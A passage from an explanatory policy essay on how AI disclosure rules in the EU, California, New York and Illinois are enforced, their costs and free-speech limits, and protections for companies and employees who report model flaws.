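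A fine based on turnover could change the decision. If the developer had a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Hiding the flaw would cost up to $1.6 billion if it were discovered, so admitting it would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was above about 32%. This assumes that the omission breaks an EU rule and that the EU imposes the maximum fine.

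The AI Office has begun to use its powers, which include evaluating models and restricting their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

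Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release; the Commission did not name their recipients. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

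By early December 2026, no fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI appears to have become public, and California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced a case under SB 53, which had applied for 11 months. New York's law was not yet in force, and no developer had published an audit under the Illinois act because it would not require audits for more than a year. The lack of cases could mean that developers complied, investigators were still working, or nobody was looking closely.

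Enforcement also requires staff who can understand what developers send them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Overseeing that many models would leave the office less time to question the few companies whose omissions matter most.

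### Cost, free speech and box-ticking

Investors in small AI companies have objected to disclosure laws. In *AI Model Facts*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that start-ups have few lawyers and would struggle to follow different rules in each state. Large companies could absorb the cost, so the rules might protect them from competition.

The final state laws address much of this. Fines for bad reports apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a powerful enough model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Perault's proposal for a short fact sheet also includes the release date and languages. The rules differ less between states than he feared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and as a national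 standard in practice.

Perault's constitutional objection is harder to dismiss. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more willing to accept a duty to disclose commercial information if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess risks to children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked one that made social media companies report on their moderation policies. Perault argues that making a developer speculate about future dangers would be unconstitutional for similar reasons.

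A developer could reasonably make that argument about a forecast of catastrophe. It would have a weaker case against reporting that a model answered 80 of 200 questions correctly, because that is a fact about a test the company has already run. SB 53 falls between these cases, since developers summarise assessments they designed themselves. Courts may find it easier to uphold a duty to report test conditions and results than a duty to give an opinion about risk. Test conditions are also often more useful than such an opinion to readers who want to know about limitations.

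Companies may also treat the duty as a form to fill in. A developer that already publishes a long system card can usually satisfy the state rules without changing much. The laws will make the most difference to companies that publish little or nothing, as some did in spring 2025. It would be better to require the summary to state the most important known limitation and how it might change the conclusion than to require more detail, which can hide a flaw as well as reveal it. An auditor could then ask staff whether they would have chosen the same limitation.

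### Protecting people who tell the truth

A company that admits a flaw may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it. New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue under their disclosure laws, but victims can still sue under other laws, such as negligence law. Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it doesn't stop a victim from relying on the facts in the report.

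Charnock and colleagues found similar concerns about embedded evaluators, who might uncover something that exposes a developer to legal risk. They suggest agreeing in advance how to publish findings, redact sensitive details and respond if a court demands documents. They do not want developers to remove findings just for being unfavourable.

Lawmakers could go further by preventing plaintiffs from using a voluntary admission as proof of fault, while still letting them prove the same facts from other evidence. US federal courts have a comparable rule for repairs. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, the victim can't use the change to prove that the product was defective. Without that rule, companies might delay repairs to avoid looking guilty. Complete immunity would be a mistake because a developer could then disclose a dangerous flaw, leave it unrepaired and avoid liability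 for the harm.

Employees need protection too, because they may be the only people who know what a report omits. In California, a developer can't punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence them, for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. If the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Illinois has similar bans and also requires such a channel.

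A tester who knew about the hidden rerun could therefore report it to the Attorney General, who would otherwise be unlikely to learn of it. But California's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, and other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The new protections also don't cover telling a journalist.

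New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so a tester there who discovers a misleading system card will have to look to other laws for protection before deciding whether to report it. In Europe, the experts behind the safety chapter warned of gaps in existing protection and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports, which it later did.
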